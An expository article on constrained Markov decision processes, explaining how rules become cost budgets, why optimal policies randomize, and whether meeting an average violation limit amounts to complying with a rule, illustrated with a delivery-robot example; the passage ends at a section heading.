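# Randomized Optimal Policies in Constrained Markov Decision Processes and What It Means to Comply with a Rule

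## Rules as costs and budgets

A constrained Markov decision process (constrained MDP) models an agent that acts step by step in a partly random environment and earns as much reward as it can while keeping one or more expected costs within limits. Researchers in control theory, robotics and reinforcement learning (machine learning by trial and error from a reward signal) use the model when a single objective does not capture what they want. In the 2020 blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, the computer scientist Csaba Szepesvári gives the examples of a government that must limit the spread of a virus while keeping the economy productive, and of driving software that must balance safety, efficiency and comfort.

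A limit on expected cost can also stand in for a rule, such as "never enter the corridor while the alarm sounds". An engineer can assign a cost of 1 to every run in which a robot breaks this rule, cap the expected cost at 0.05, and have an algorithm find the behavior with the highest expected reward under the cap. The rule has no exceptions, but the cap allows the robot to break it in up to one run in twenty on average. This raises the question of whether a robot that deliberately uses this allowance still complies with the rule. The mathematics can make the question more precise, but it probably cannot answer it.

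### States, policies and runs

An unconstrained Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. At each step the agent observes the current state and takes an action. The action brings a reward and leads to a next state, whose probability depends only on the current state and the action. A run is one complete episode, and its history is the states and actions up to the present step.

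In *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies*, Xuan and Wang (2026) define a policy in the most general way, as a function from the history to a probability distribution over the available actions. These policies differ in two independent ways. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, while a history-dependent policy may treat the same state differently depending on what came before. A deterministic policy specifies exactly one action each time, while a randomized policy gives positive probability to two or more actions in at least one state or after at least one history. A robot that always waits at a locked door follows a stationary deterministic policy. If it waits on its first visit and turns back on its second, its policy is still deterministic but depends on the history. If it flips a coin on every visit to decide whether to wait or turn back,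 its policy is stationary and randomized.

(The vocabulary varies. In model checking, the automated verification of systems against formal properties, Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008), in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, call a policy a strategy, a deterministic one pure and a stationary one memoryless. Xuan and Wang write "stochastic" for randomized.)

Runs differ even under a deterministic policy, because the environment is random too. A policy's violation probability is the probability that a run breaks the rule, accounting for randomness in both the policy and the environment. A robot could therefore have a violation probability of 5% because it steers away from the corridor but skids into it on 5% of runs, or because it deliberately drives in that often.

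A constrained MDP adds a cost cₜ at each step t, next to the reward rₜ, and a budget B:

maximize E[r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + …] subject to E[c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + …] ≤ B,

where E stands for the expected value, the average over all the ways a run might go. There can be several costs, each with its own budget. Szepesvári writes the constraints as lower limits on additional rewards, which comes to the same thing after a change of sign. The maximum ranges over all policies, including those that use the whole history and those that randomize.

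### From a rule to a cost

Rules usually start out as sentences, and somebody has to turn them into the numbers cₜ. Linear temporal logic, a formal language for properties of sequences, is a common halfway house. Its formulas combine plain facts about a state, such as "the alarm is sounding", with operators such as always, eventually, next and until. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use it for traffic rules of the kind "stop at a red light until it turns green". In this language the corridor rule is

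always not (alarm and corridor).

This is a safety formula. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the class by means of bad prefixes: whenever a run violates the formula, some finite opening stretch of the run already makes the violation certain, whatever happens afterwards. Once the robot has been in the corridor during an alarm, no later good conduct repairs the run. ("Eventually reach the goal" is different, since no finite stretch of failure rules out success later.) For every safety formula there is a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many internal states, that detects exactly the bad prefixes. The corridor rule needs only two states, and a run starts in "kept":

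| Automaton state | If alarm and corridor are both true | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| kept | move to broken | stay in kept |
| broken | stay in broken | stay in broken |

The next step is to pair the automaton state with the environment state. The environment state "alarm on, robot in the lobby" becomes two states in the combined process, one with "kept" attached and one with "broken". The pairing matters because a cost in an MDP may depend only on the present state and action (and perhaps the next state), while a rule may depend on the past. For example, one rule in *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Quint, Xu and colleagues, 2019) forbids an agent to move left, right, left and right in succession. The agent's current position does not show whether it has just done so, but the automaton state does. The corridor rule needs less memory, because the present state is enough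 to identify a violation and the automaton only has to record whether one has already happened.

That record makes it possible to charge once. Put a cost of 1 on the move from "kept" to "broken" and a cost of 0 on everything else. The total cost C of a run is then 1 if the run breaks the rule and 0 if it does not, so

E[C] = 1 × P(the run breaks the rule) + 0 × P(the run keeps it) = violation probability.

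*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) uses a slightly different version of the same device. In its model, an agent that enters the unsafe region first passes through a marker state with a cost of 1, then stays forever in a state with a cost of 0.

*Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints* (Belzner and Wirsing, 2021) instead assigns a cost to every violating step of an "always" rule, because a count of violations gives a learning algorithm a finer signal than a yes or no. A run still keeps the rule exactly when its total cost is zero, but the expected total is now the average number of violating steps rather than the probability of a violation. Suppose a robot breaks the corridor rule on 1% of runs and stays in the corridor for ten steps each time. Its violation probability is 0.01 and its expected cost is 0.1,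 so a budget of 0.05 on the expected cost would exclude its policy even though the violation probability is below 0.05.

The error is at least in the cautious direction. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) note in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the probability of ever being unsafe is at most the expected number of unsafe steps, so a limit on the expected number guarantees the same limit on the probability, but the converse does not hold. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), who trained controllers for a humanoid robot and a small drone, stress in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the two limits are therefore not equivalent. Belzner and Wirsing avoid the problem by keeping the count as a training signal and placing the requirement on the probability that the count is zero.

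### What discounting does to a rule

A popular formulation in reinforcement learning discounts the future. With a discount factor γ slightly below 1, a reward or cost at step t counts for only γᵗ of its face value. For rewards this can make good sense, since early progress is often worth more than late progress. For a rule it is odd. The expected discounted cost of the corridor rule is

P(first violation at step 0) + γ × P(first violation at step 1) + γ² × P(first violation at step 2) + …,

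and this sum is not the violation probability. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 0 costs 1, a violation at step 100 costs about 0.37, and a violation at step 300 costs about 0.049. So a robot that waits for 300 steps and then enters the corridor, with the alarm sounding, on every single run would stay within a discounted budget of 0.05. Its violation probability is 1.

Wagener and colleagues interpret the discounted number as a weighted average of violation probabilities over horizons of different lengths, with weights that shrink exponentially as the horizon grows. Equivalently, it is what the violation probability would be if each run had a chance of 1 − γ of ending after every step. If real runs don't end this way, the number is not their actual violation probability.

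*On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints* (Savas, Verginis and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an agent can always lower its cost by delaying. The agent can stay where it is at no cost or move to a target at a cost of 1, and it must reach the target with probability one. If it moves with probability δ at each step, it meets this requirement for any positive δ, and its expected discounted cost is δ / (1 − β(1 − δ)), where β is the discount factor. This cost approaches zero as δ does, and no policy is optimal because a smaller positive δ always gives a lower cost. Savas and colleagues write that the agent "exploits the discounting in the costs". The move doesn't violate a rule in their example, but if it did, an agent with a very small δ would be certain to break the rule eventually, at an expected discounted cost near zero.

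How much discounting matters in practice depends on the length of a run. Mestres and colleagues calculate its effect for a cost that counts unsafe steps. Without discounting, their constraint guarantees exactly the intended limit on the violation probability. With γ = 0.99, runs of 101 steps and an intended limit of 0.05, it guarantees only a limit of about 0.086. They discounted anyway because it worked better in their experiments, and they note that a tighter allowance restores the exact guarantee.

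Current work differs on whether to discount violations. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues discount the reward but not the violation probability, which seems to me the right choice for rules.

Zhang and colleagues discount both and sum the costs of several rules, weighting each rule differently, so their "safety budget" does not cap the share of runs that break a rule. A budget of 0.05 means "at most 5% of runs" only if the cost is undiscounted and charged once.

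### Three forms of constraint

McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, sets out three forms of limit on a random total that recur throughout the literature. C is again the total cost of a run, and the right-hand column gives the meaning of each form when a run's first violation costs 1 and any later ones cost nothing.

| Form | Requirement | Meaning for a rule |
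|---|---|---|
| Expectation | E[C] ≤ B | violation probability at most B |
| Chance | P(C > B) ≤ δ | with B = 0, violation probability at most δ |
| Almost-sure | P(C ≤ B) = 1 | with any B below 1, violation probability zero |

The first two rows coincide because C can only be 0 or 1, so the probability that C is greater than 0 equals E[C]. An expectation constraint with budget 0.05 therefore admits the same policies as a chance constraint with B = 0 and δ = 0.05. The almost-sure form is far stricter. It requires C to be at most 0.05 on every run, which means C must be 0 on every run.

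When costs can accumulate within a run, all three forms differ. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives an example in which going left brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage, and going right ends the run. Under an almost-sure limit of 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right, so every run has exactly 5 units of damage. Under an expectation limit of 5, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 at each step. The average damage is still 5, but one run in six has none and about one in three has more than 5.

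Of the three forms, the almost-sure one is closest to the word "never". Engineers may settle for less for two different reasons, and either can lead to the same budget. First, "never" may be impossible to guarantee. On a slippery floor, for example, every policy may carry some risk of sliding into the corridor. The lowest violation probability that any policy can achieve is the unavoidable violation probability, and no policy can meet a budget below it. Second, breaking the rule can improve performance. Xuan and Wang mention surveillance drones that must return to base for inspection and recharging, and suggest that mission efficiency may justify some risk of losing drones.

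### The delivery robot

A small example shows the second reason on its own. A delivery robot finds the alarm sounding at the start of every run, and its route leads through the corridor. It can wait until the alarm stops, which keeps the rule, or enter, which breaks it. Waiting is always possible and always works, so the unavoidable violation probability is zero and every violation is the robot's choice. Runs differ in how much the robot gains by entering, and the robot knows which type of run it is on before it decides.

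| Type of run | Probability | Reward gained by entering instead of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0.90 | 4 |
| busy | 0.06 | 10 |
| urgent | 0.04 | 30 |

The budget is 0.05. A policy here comes down to three numbers: the probabilities x, y and z of entering on an ordinary, a busy and an urgent run. The expected gain over always waiting is 0.90 × 4x + 0.06 × 10y + 0.04 × 30z, and the constrained MDP is

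maximize 3.6x + 0.6y + 1.2z subject to 0.90x + 0.06y + 0.04z ≤ 0.05.

A robot that always waits has a violation probability of 0 but gains nothing, while one that always enters gains 5.4 per run on average but exceeds the budget twentyfold.

Suppose the robot plans to break the rule on exactly 5% of runs. It meets its specification, but does it comply with the rule? One answer is yes, because its violation probability stays within the overall budget. A stricter answer also requires the robot to act predictably, taking the same action whenever it faces the same situation. Others would say that the limit must hold on every run or after every history, not just on average over runs. One could also hold that any planned violation breaks the rule, however rare it is.

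## Why the best policy within a budget randomizes, and where it breaks the rule

People who answer that question differently can still agree on what the best policy within the budget looks like, because it follows from arithmetic.

Every 1% of runs on which the robot enters uses 0.01 of the budget, whatever type of run it is. So the robot should enter where a single entry gains the most. Urgent runs come first, at 30 each. Entering on all of them uses 0.04 and leaves 0.01. Busy runs come next, at 10 each, but entering on all of them would use 0.06, so the robot can afford to enter on only one in six. Nothing remains for ordinary runs. The solution is x = 0, y = 1/6 and z = 1, with an expected gain of

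0.04 × 30 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.3.

A robot that spread its violations evenly, entering on 5% of runs of every type, would use the same budget and gain only 0.27.

The robot therefore enters at random on busy runs, with probability 1/6, and enters every time on urgent runs. Both behaviors appear in constrained MDPs generally, not just with these numbers.

### A linear program over occupancy measures

The robot makes one decision per run, which is why ranking the types by gain was enough. In longer runs an action also changes which states the agent reaches later, and a simple ranking no longer works. The standard remedy is to describe a policy by its occupancy measure, the expected number of times n(s, a) that it takes action a in state s during a run. Expected reward and expected cost are then plain weighted sums:

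expected reward = Σ r(s, a) n(s, a), expected cost = Σ c(s, a) n(s, a).

Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same expected reward and expected cost, even if they differ in other ways. Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum write in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs* that finding the best occupancy measure is typically the most important step in solving a constrained problem.

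Not every table of non-negative numbers is an occupancy measure, because the agent must act in a state exactly as often as it finds itself there. Let μ(s) be the probability that a run starts in state s, and P(s | s′, a′) the probability that action a′ in state s′ leads to s. The constrained MDP becomes

maximize Σ r(s, a) n(s, a)

subject to

- Σₐ n(s, a) = μ(s) + Σ P(s | s′, a′) n(s′, a′) for every state s,
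- Σ c(s, a) n(s, a) ≤ B,
- n(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state and action.

The first line is a balance equation that sets the actions taken in s equal to the starts in s plus the arrivals in s. (With discounting, the last sum is multiplied by γ.) Everything is linear in n, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves routinely even when it is large.

To recover a policy from a solution, divide. The probability of taking action a in state s is n(s, a) divided by the total of n over all actions in s. For the delivery robot, whose runs start in one of three states and involve one choice, the solution is:

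| Type of run | n(enter) | n(wait) | Probability of entering |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| busy | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1/6 |
| urgent | 0.04 | 0 | 1 |

The same division explains why the agent gains nothing from remembering more than its current state. Take any policy, however elaborately it uses the history, and compute its occupancy measure. Dividing gives a stationary policy. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári proves for the discounted case that this stationary policy has the same occupancy measure as the original, because the balance equations have only one solution once the action probabilities are in place. Its reward and its cost are therefore the same too. (Whatever memory the rule itself needs is already part of the state, through the automaton.)

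The cost used to represent a rule should be undiscounted, but the expected number of visits to a state can then be infinite if runs never end. *Expected total cost criterion for Markov decision processes under constraints* shows that the linear program still gives the right optimum, and that randomized stationary policies still suffice, without the usual assumption that the process is transient or absorbing (roughly, that runs eventually end).

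### One budget, one coin

The linear program also shows that the agent needs little randomization. If a linear program of this kind has an optimal solution, it has one with no more positive variables than constraints, not counting the constraints n ≥ 0.

If an optimal solution has more positive variables than constraints, we can adjust those variables together, in either of two opposite directions, without affecting any constraint. The objective is linear, so if the adjustment changed the reward, one of the two directions would raise it. That would contradict optimality, so the reward must stay the same. We can therefore keep adjusting until one of the variables reaches zero, and repeat this until there are no more positive variables than constraints.

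There is one balance equation per state, and every state the agent visits needs at least one positive variable, because the agent has to do something there. Without a budget, the two numbers match, leaving one action per state, so an ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy. A budget adds one constraint, which allows one more positive variable, so the policy can use a second action in one state. The robot's table has four positive entries, matching its three types of run plus one budget.

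With K budgets, an optimal policy needs at most K extra actions beyond one per state. They may be in K different states, or all in one state, where the agent then randomizes among K + 1 actions. If the best unconstrained policy already meets the budgets, the agent needs no extra actions.

At least one optimal policy randomizes this little, but others can randomize more. Suppose half of the busy runs are in the morning and half are in the evening, with the same gain of 10. The robot can enter on one in six morning runs and one in six evening runs, which takes two coins, or on one in three morning runs and no evening runs, which takes one. Both policies gain 1.3.

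Researchers reached the bound in stages. Linear programs have been used for Markov decision problems since the 1960s, when *On Sequential Decisions and Markov Chains* derived optimal control rules from them. *Some Remarks on Finite Horizon Markovian Decision Models* then noted that they are better suited to problems with many side constraints, which dynamic programming (working backwards from the end of a run) handles badly. *Constrained Markov Decision Chains* (Derman and Veinott, 1972) gave an algorithm for minimizing long-run average cost under linear constraints on how often the agent takes each action in each state.

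Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, had computer and communication systems in mind, where an operator might want an absolute limit on how often the system crashes. They proved that with one limit on average cost, the best policy is either deterministic or a mixture that picks between two deterministic policies with a biased coin at every step. Those two policies could differ in many states, but Beutler and Ross reported a stronger result in a note added just before publication: the agent needs to randomize between two actions in at most one state. In *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, Ross used a linear program to show that with K constraints, the agent needs to randomize in at most K states. The result for finite models is now textbook material, and Szepesvári cites Eitan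 Altman's book on constrained MDPs for it. Feinberg and Shwartz proved the discounted version for countably many states in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996).

A policy that randomizes in only a few states can still randomize many times in one run. A robot that randomizes only at one door, but passes that door a hundred times per run, makes a hundred random choices. Feinberg and Shwartz therefore also constructed an optimal policy that randomizes only before some fixed step and is deterministic and stationary from then on. With M constraints, randomization adds at most M actions in total across all the states and steps before that point. They describe it as a "pleasing aesthetic property" of such policies that the number of constraints bounds the amount of randomization on every run.

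The guarantee of at most one randomized state applies when reward and cost have the same discount factor, as Geibel and Wysotzki (2005) note in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*. They treat the probability of entering a dangerous state as an undiscounted cost of 1 per run, just as the corridor rule does. When the discount factors differ, as they do when Hamel-De le Court and colleagues discount reward but not violations, the best policy may have to depend on the time as well as the state. If runs have a maximum length, this can be fixed by adding a clock to the state, so that the factor γᵗ becomes part of the reward for acting at time t. The counting argument then still holds, except that the one randomized "state" is now a state at a particular time.

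### The price of violation

There is a second way to solve the robot's problem, and it tells more about where the violations fall. Suppose that the robot has no budget but pays a fine of λ for every violation. It would then enter whenever the gain exceeds the fine, and its expected gain after fines would be

0.90 × max(4 − λ, 0) + 0.06 × max(10 − λ, 0) + 0.04 × max(30 − λ, 0).

A policy that stays within the budget pays at most 0.05λ in expected fines. Its gain before fines can therefore never exceed the sum above plus 0.05λ. This holds for every λ ≥ 0, so each value of λ gives a ceiling on what the robot can achieve. At λ = 4 the ceiling is 1.6, at λ = 30 it is 1.5, and the lowest ceiling is at λ = 10:

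0.05 × 10 + 0.04 × 20 = 1.3.

The policy found earlier gains exactly 1.3, so no policy within the budget can do better.

Finding the lowest ceiling is the dual of the original linear program, and the fine that achieves it is the Lagrange multiplier of the budget, or the price of violation. Altman (1998) derived the corresponding dual for total expected costs in models with countably many states. For the robot, a price of 10 means that raising the budget from 0.05 to 0.06 would add 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 to the expected gain, because the robot would spend the extra allowance on busy runs. The price changes once the budget is large enough to cover a whole type:

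| Budget | Price | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| between 0 and 0.04 | 30 | flips a coin on urgent runs, waits otherwise |
| between 0.04 and 0.10 | 10 | enters on urgent runs, flips a coin on busy runs |
| between 0.10 and 1 | 4 | enters on urgent and busy runs, flips a coin on ordinary runs |

Randomizing is unnecessary only at budgets of 0, 0.04, 0.10 and 1, where a deterministic policy uses the whole allowance. An engineer may instead pick 0.05 because it is a round number. The best deterministic policy at that budget enters only on urgent runs and leaves a fifth of the allowance unused.

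The four policies at these budgets are the efficient deterministic ones, meaning that no other policy, randomized or not, gains more without more violations or has fewer violations without gaining less. *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes* (Mifrani and Noll, 2025) gives an algorithm that lists all efficient deterministic policies for problems with several objectives and a fixed number of steps. With such a list, an engineer could see before choosing a budget how much more a policy could gain with each additional violation.

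Beutler and Ross work out how to randomize by varying the penalty per unit of cost. As the penalty rises, the cost of the best policy can only fall or stay the same, but it may fall in jumps. For the robot, the best policy violates the rule on 10% of runs at any penalty just below 10, and on 4% at any penalty just above 10. No penalty leads to a deterministic policy that violates the rule on exactly 5% of runs, which is the limit. Beutler and Ross find the penalty at which the cost jumps across the limit, take one policy from each side of the jump, and mix the two in the proportion that meets the limit exactly.

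The fine alone doesn't determine that proportion. At a fine of exactly 10, entering on a busy run gains 10 and loses 10, so always entering, never entering and entering with any probability in between are equally good. Only the budget determines that the probability should be 1/6. Szepesvári calls the belief that the right fine is enough the "scalarization fallacy", and it is one reason training methods that adjust a fine can fail to settle on the right mixture.

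Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm makes the same trade-off but puts the weight on value instead of risk. It multiplies a policy's value by ξ and subtracts its risk, so the weight on risk relative to value is 1/ξ. It starts at ξ = 0, where this relative weight is infinite, and raises ξ until the risk exceeds the limit. Geibel and Wysotzki point out that when reward and risk have the same discount factor, this is equivalent to keeping the original reward and adding a penalty of 1/ξ for entering a dangerous state. The algorithm searches only among deterministic policies, so it stops at one side of the jump.

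### Certain violation in rare situations

With a price in hand, the pattern of violations is easy to state:

- where the gain from a violation is below the price, the agent keeps the rule;
- where the gain equals the price, it may flip a coin;
- where the gain is above the price, it breaks the rule every time.

The robot breaks the rule on every urgent run, which is easy to overlook when the specification mentions only an overall limit of 5%. Someone who works in the corridor only during urgent runs will never see it comply. The average stays low because urgent runs make up only 4% of all runs, although they account for 80% of the violations.

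The robot prioritizes runs by gain, not by rarity. Suppose that one run in a thousand is of a further type with a gain of 8, replacing ordinary ones. The price is still 10, which exceeds that gain, so the robot waits on all of these runs even though entering on them would use almost none of the budget. Rarity does affect whether the budget covers every run of a type. If urgent runs made up 20% of all runs instead of 4% (with fewer ordinary ones), they would still come first, but the budget would cover only a quarter of them. The price would be 30, and the robot would choose at random whether to enter on each urgent run and wait on all others.

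An action is worth taking when its gain per unit of violation probability exceeds the penalty per violation. Suppose a robot can drive fast past the corridor, which gains 2 and brings a 10% chance of skidding into it. The gain per unit is 2 / 0.1 = 20. If the penalty is 10, the robot drives fast every time, even though the gain of 2 is smaller than the 10 it could get by entering on a busy run. In a longer problem, the gain is the change in expected reward over the rest of the run, and the violation probability is the change in the probability that the run breaks the rule.

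Counting the cost only once per run also concentrates violations in runs that already contain one. After the first violation the automaton is in "broken", where further violations add no cost. If a second alarm sounds later in the same run, the best policy enters whenever doing so increases the reward. A run with twenty violations counts the same toward the violation probability as a run with one, so an engineer who cares about the number of violations has to include it in the cost.

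### Flipping the coin before the run

The robot does not need to carry its coin into the building. Consider two deterministic policies. The cautious one enters on urgent runs only, which gives a violation probability of 0.04 and a gain of 1.2. The bold one enters on urgent and busy runs, with a violation probability of 0.10 and a gain of 1.8. Before each run, an operator picks the cautious policy with probability 5/6 and the bold one with probability 1/6. Then

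violation probability = 5/6 × 0.04 + 1/6 × 0.10 = 0.05,

expected gain = 5/6 × 1.2 + 1/6 × 1.8 = 1.3.

Both numbers match those of the policy that randomizes on busy runs. But the bold policy breaks the rule at twice the budgeted rate, and the operator uses it on one run in six. If the operator instead picked a policy once per robot, a large fleet would still break the rule on about 5% of runs on average, but one robot in six would break it on 10% of its runs for as long as it was in service.

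This kind of exchange is always possible in finite discounted problems. An optimal policy for K budgets corresponds to a random choice, made once at the start, among at most K + 1 deterministic policies. *Splitting randomized stationary policies in total-reward Markov decision processes* (Feinberg and Rothblum, 2012) sharpens this result with an efficient algorithm that produces the deterministic policies in a sequence where each differs from the next in exactly one state. With one budget there are at most two policies, and they differ in a single state, just as the cautious and bold policies differ only on busy runs.

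Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum (2012), in *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints*, study an agent that repeatedly chooses which of several random processes to advance. With W constraints, they find an optimal solution that picks one of W + 1 priority rules at random at the start. Each of these rules would be optimal if a particular set of fines replaced the constraints. The robot's two policies fit this description. At a fine of 10 per violation, the cautious policy nets 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8 and the bold one nets 1.8 − 1.0 = 0.8.

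In the robot example, the coin's probability on busy runs equals the probability of the bold policy (both are 1/6) only because the robot faces the choice at most once per run. Beutler and Ross warn in a footnote against assuming that the long-run behavior of a step-by-step mixture is the weighted average of its parts' behavior.

A variation on the corridor shows what can happen. The robot stands at the entrance while the alarm sounds. At each step it enters with probability 1/3 and otherwise waits, and after each wait the alarm stops with probability 1/2. The probability v that it eventually enters during the alarm satisfies

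v = 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 × v, so v = 1/2.

Entering with probability 1/3 at every step thus corresponds to choosing once, before the run, between "enter at once" and "never enter" with probability 1/2 each. The general formula in Denardo and colleagues gives the same answer. The weight of the policy that always takes a given action in the randomized state is the expected number of times the original policy takes that action there, divided by the expected number of visits to that state under the policy that always takes it. For entering, this is 1/2 divided by 1, or 1/2.

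These two ways of flipping have the same occupancy measure, and therefore the same expected reward and expected cost, but they don't produce the same runs. The difference matters to someone who cares what the robot will do next, given what it has done so far. If the robot flips once before the run, a bystander who sees it wait once knows that it will not enter during this alarm. If it flips at every step, its chance of entering later is still 1/2 after any number of waits, as long as the alarm continues. Denardo and colleagues cite an example in which no initial mixture of deterministic stationary policies reproduces the runs of a step-by-step coin.

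### The right coin depends on where runs start

In an ordinary MDP, one policy can be optimal for every starting state, so an agent that knows its current state does not need to know how likely it was to start in a different one. Adding a budget removes this property, as Szepesvári shows with a two-state example.

The states are L (left) and R (right). In L the agent can stay, which earns nothing, or move right, which earns a reward of 1 but scores −1 on a second measure. In R it can only stay, which earns 1 on both. The expected score on the second measure must be at least 0. Only the first step counts, because the example sets the discount factor to 0. Let β be the probability of starting in L, and p the probability of staying there. Then

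expected reward = β(1 − p) + (1 − β),

expected second score = −β(1 − p) + (1 − β).

The reward falls as p rises, so the agent wants the smallest p that keeps the second score at 0 or above. For β above 1/2 this is

p* = (2β − 1) / β.

The agent in L should stay with probability 1/3 if 60% of runs start there, with probability 3/4 if 80% do, and always if all do. Its options and their consequences are the same in each case. The only difference is how often other runs start in R and earn the credit that a move from L uses up. For any β strictly between 1/2 and 1, the randomized policy earns 2(1 − β), twice as much as always staying, which is the only deterministic stationary policy that meets the constraint.

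The delivery robot has the same property. If urgent runs made up only 2% of all runs, with ordinary runs taking their place, 0.03 of the budget would be left for busy runs and the robot would enter on half of them. If urgent runs made up 5%, it would enter on none. So whether the robot should enter on a given busy run depends on how common urgent runs are, which nobody can learn by examining that run.

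This also makes the guarantee fragile. Suppose an engineer computes the policy for 4% urgent runs and then deploys the robot in a building where 10% of runs are urgent, with the extra urgent runs again replacing ordinary ones. The robot still behaves as designed on every type of run, but its violation probability is 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11, more than double the budget.

### When the environment supplies the coin

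The need to randomize comes partly from modeling the world as a short list of states. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (Feinberg, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak, 2019) notes that deterministic policies do not suffice in general, but proves that, under conditions on the rewards and transitions, an optimal deterministic stationary policy exists whenever the starting distribution and the transition probabilities are atomless, meaning that no single state has positive probability. *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (Feinberg and Piunovskiy) shows that in such problems every policy has a deterministic counterpart with the same expected total on every measure.

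This is because a continuous state contains irrelevant detail that an agent can use in place of a die. Suppose that the robot's battery charge varies continuously from run to run and is unrelated to what the robot gains by entering. The robot can then enter on every urgent run, and on a busy run exactly when the charge is in the lowest sixth of its usual range. This policy is deterministic, gains 1.3 and has a violation probability of 0.05. (A real sensor has finite precision, so the match may not be exact, but the error is tiny when there are many possible readings.) An engineer who knows the charge can predict every entry, but to anyone else the robot looks just as random as it did with the die.

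## The view that staying within the overall budget is compliance

If the robot is judged only by its violation probability, it doesn't matter whether it decides by a die roll or a battery reading, or that it enters on every urgent run. On this view, the robot complies because it breaks the rule on 5% of runs and the limit was 5%.

This is roughly how people think in operations research, probabilistic model checking and most of constrained reinforcement learning, although they seldom use the word "comply". They call a policy feasible if it meets its constraints, then look for the feasible policy that earns the most reward. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, note that researchers in safe reinforcement learning typically start with a limit on expected accumulated cost.

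### Why a limit and not a prohibition

The best argument for the view is that chance can make some violations unavoidable. Suppose the floor is slippery, and even the most careful policy slides into the corridor on 2% of runs. If compliance required a violation probability of zero, no policy would comply, and the rule could not separate a careful robot from a reckless one, whereas a limit of 3% can. The problem is worse when disturbances are unbounded, as when a gust of wind can have any strength. Shen and colleagues point out that no controller can then guarantee a given probability of staying safe forever, so they require safety only over a fixed number of future steps.

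This argument justifies only a limit at or slightly above the unavoidable violation probability, which is zero for the delivery robot, so it doesn't cover that case. To defend the robot, a holder of the view must also assume that whoever set the limit knew about the trade-off and accepted it. That is plausibly true of an operator who sets an absolute limit on how often a computer system crashes, as in Beutler and Ross's work.

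Two practical arguments also support this view. An engineer can check whether a policy meets a limit on the violation probability, and a computer can find the best policy within that limit in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size.

### A threshold is a property of the policy

In model checking, the requirement on the robot looks like this:

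Pr(always not (alarm and corridor)) ≥ 0.95.

The formula in parentheses is true or false of a single run, but the requirement as a whole is about the probability that a run satisfies the formula. Once the robot has a policy and a starting state, it has no choices left, and the MDP becomes a Markov chain, which moves from one history to the next with fixed probabilities. The probability of satisfying the formula is then definite, and the requirement is true if that probability is at least 0.95. A run in which the robot enters the corridor violates the formula but doesn't refute the requirement. Even a thousand violations wouldn't refute it if there were enough runs in total, because violations add up at any positive rate.

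Engineers can also use such a threshold to verify a system's components separately. Etessami and colleagues give a proof rule for systems in which one component feeds another. Suppose the first component's output has property A with probability at least 0.95, and the second component, given any input with that guarantee, produces output with property B with probability at least 0.9. Then the combined system produces output with property B with probability at least 0.9.

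### Several thresholds at once

Real specifications usually contain more than one requirement. Etessami and colleagues therefore ask whether some policy makes each property φᵢ hold with probability at least rᵢ. In their example, a server has two clients, and every request from each client should eventually receive a response, but serving one client better may mean serving the other worse.

Their smallest example has three actions and two targets:

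| Action | Probability of reaching target 1 | Probability of reaching target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.6 | 0 |
| a₂ | 0 | 0.8 |
| a₃ | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose a specification requires at least 0.55 for target 1 and at least 0.25 for target 2. No single action meets both thresholds, but choosing between a₁ and a₃ with a fair coin flip meets them exactly.

For general properties, their algorithm turns the query into a linear program:

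1. Build an automaton for each property and pair the automaton states with the environment states, as with the corridor rule.
2. For each set of properties, find the states from which some policy can satisfy the whole set with probability one. Give each of these states an exit to a new final state, labeled with the properties in the set.
3. Remove the states from which the agent cannot reach any final state, which allows the expected numbers of visits to stay finite.
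4. Solve a linear program over the occupancy measure, with the usual balance equations and one extra constraint per property: the expected number of arrivals in final states labeled φᵢ must be at least rᵢ.

A run arrives in a final state at most once, so the expected number of arrivals in step 4 is a probability. If the program has a solution, dividing the entries gives a randomized policy, as before. The running time is polynomial in the size of the MDP. It can be doubly exponential in the length of the temporal-logic formulas, but that is already the worst case for a single formula, and the model is usually far larger than the formulas.

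Another of their examples shows that an agent may need both memory and randomization. In one state, the agent has two moves: one always brings it back, and the other takes it permanently to a second state. The specification requires that each state have a positive probability of being visited infinitely often. Under a deterministic policy, the agent either leaves the first state at some point or never does, so one of the two probabilities is zero. If the agent flips the same coin on every visit, it eventually leaves with probability one. The agent can meet the specification by flipping a coin only on the first visit and, if the result is to stay, staying on every later visit.

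### How few deterministic policies an agent must mix

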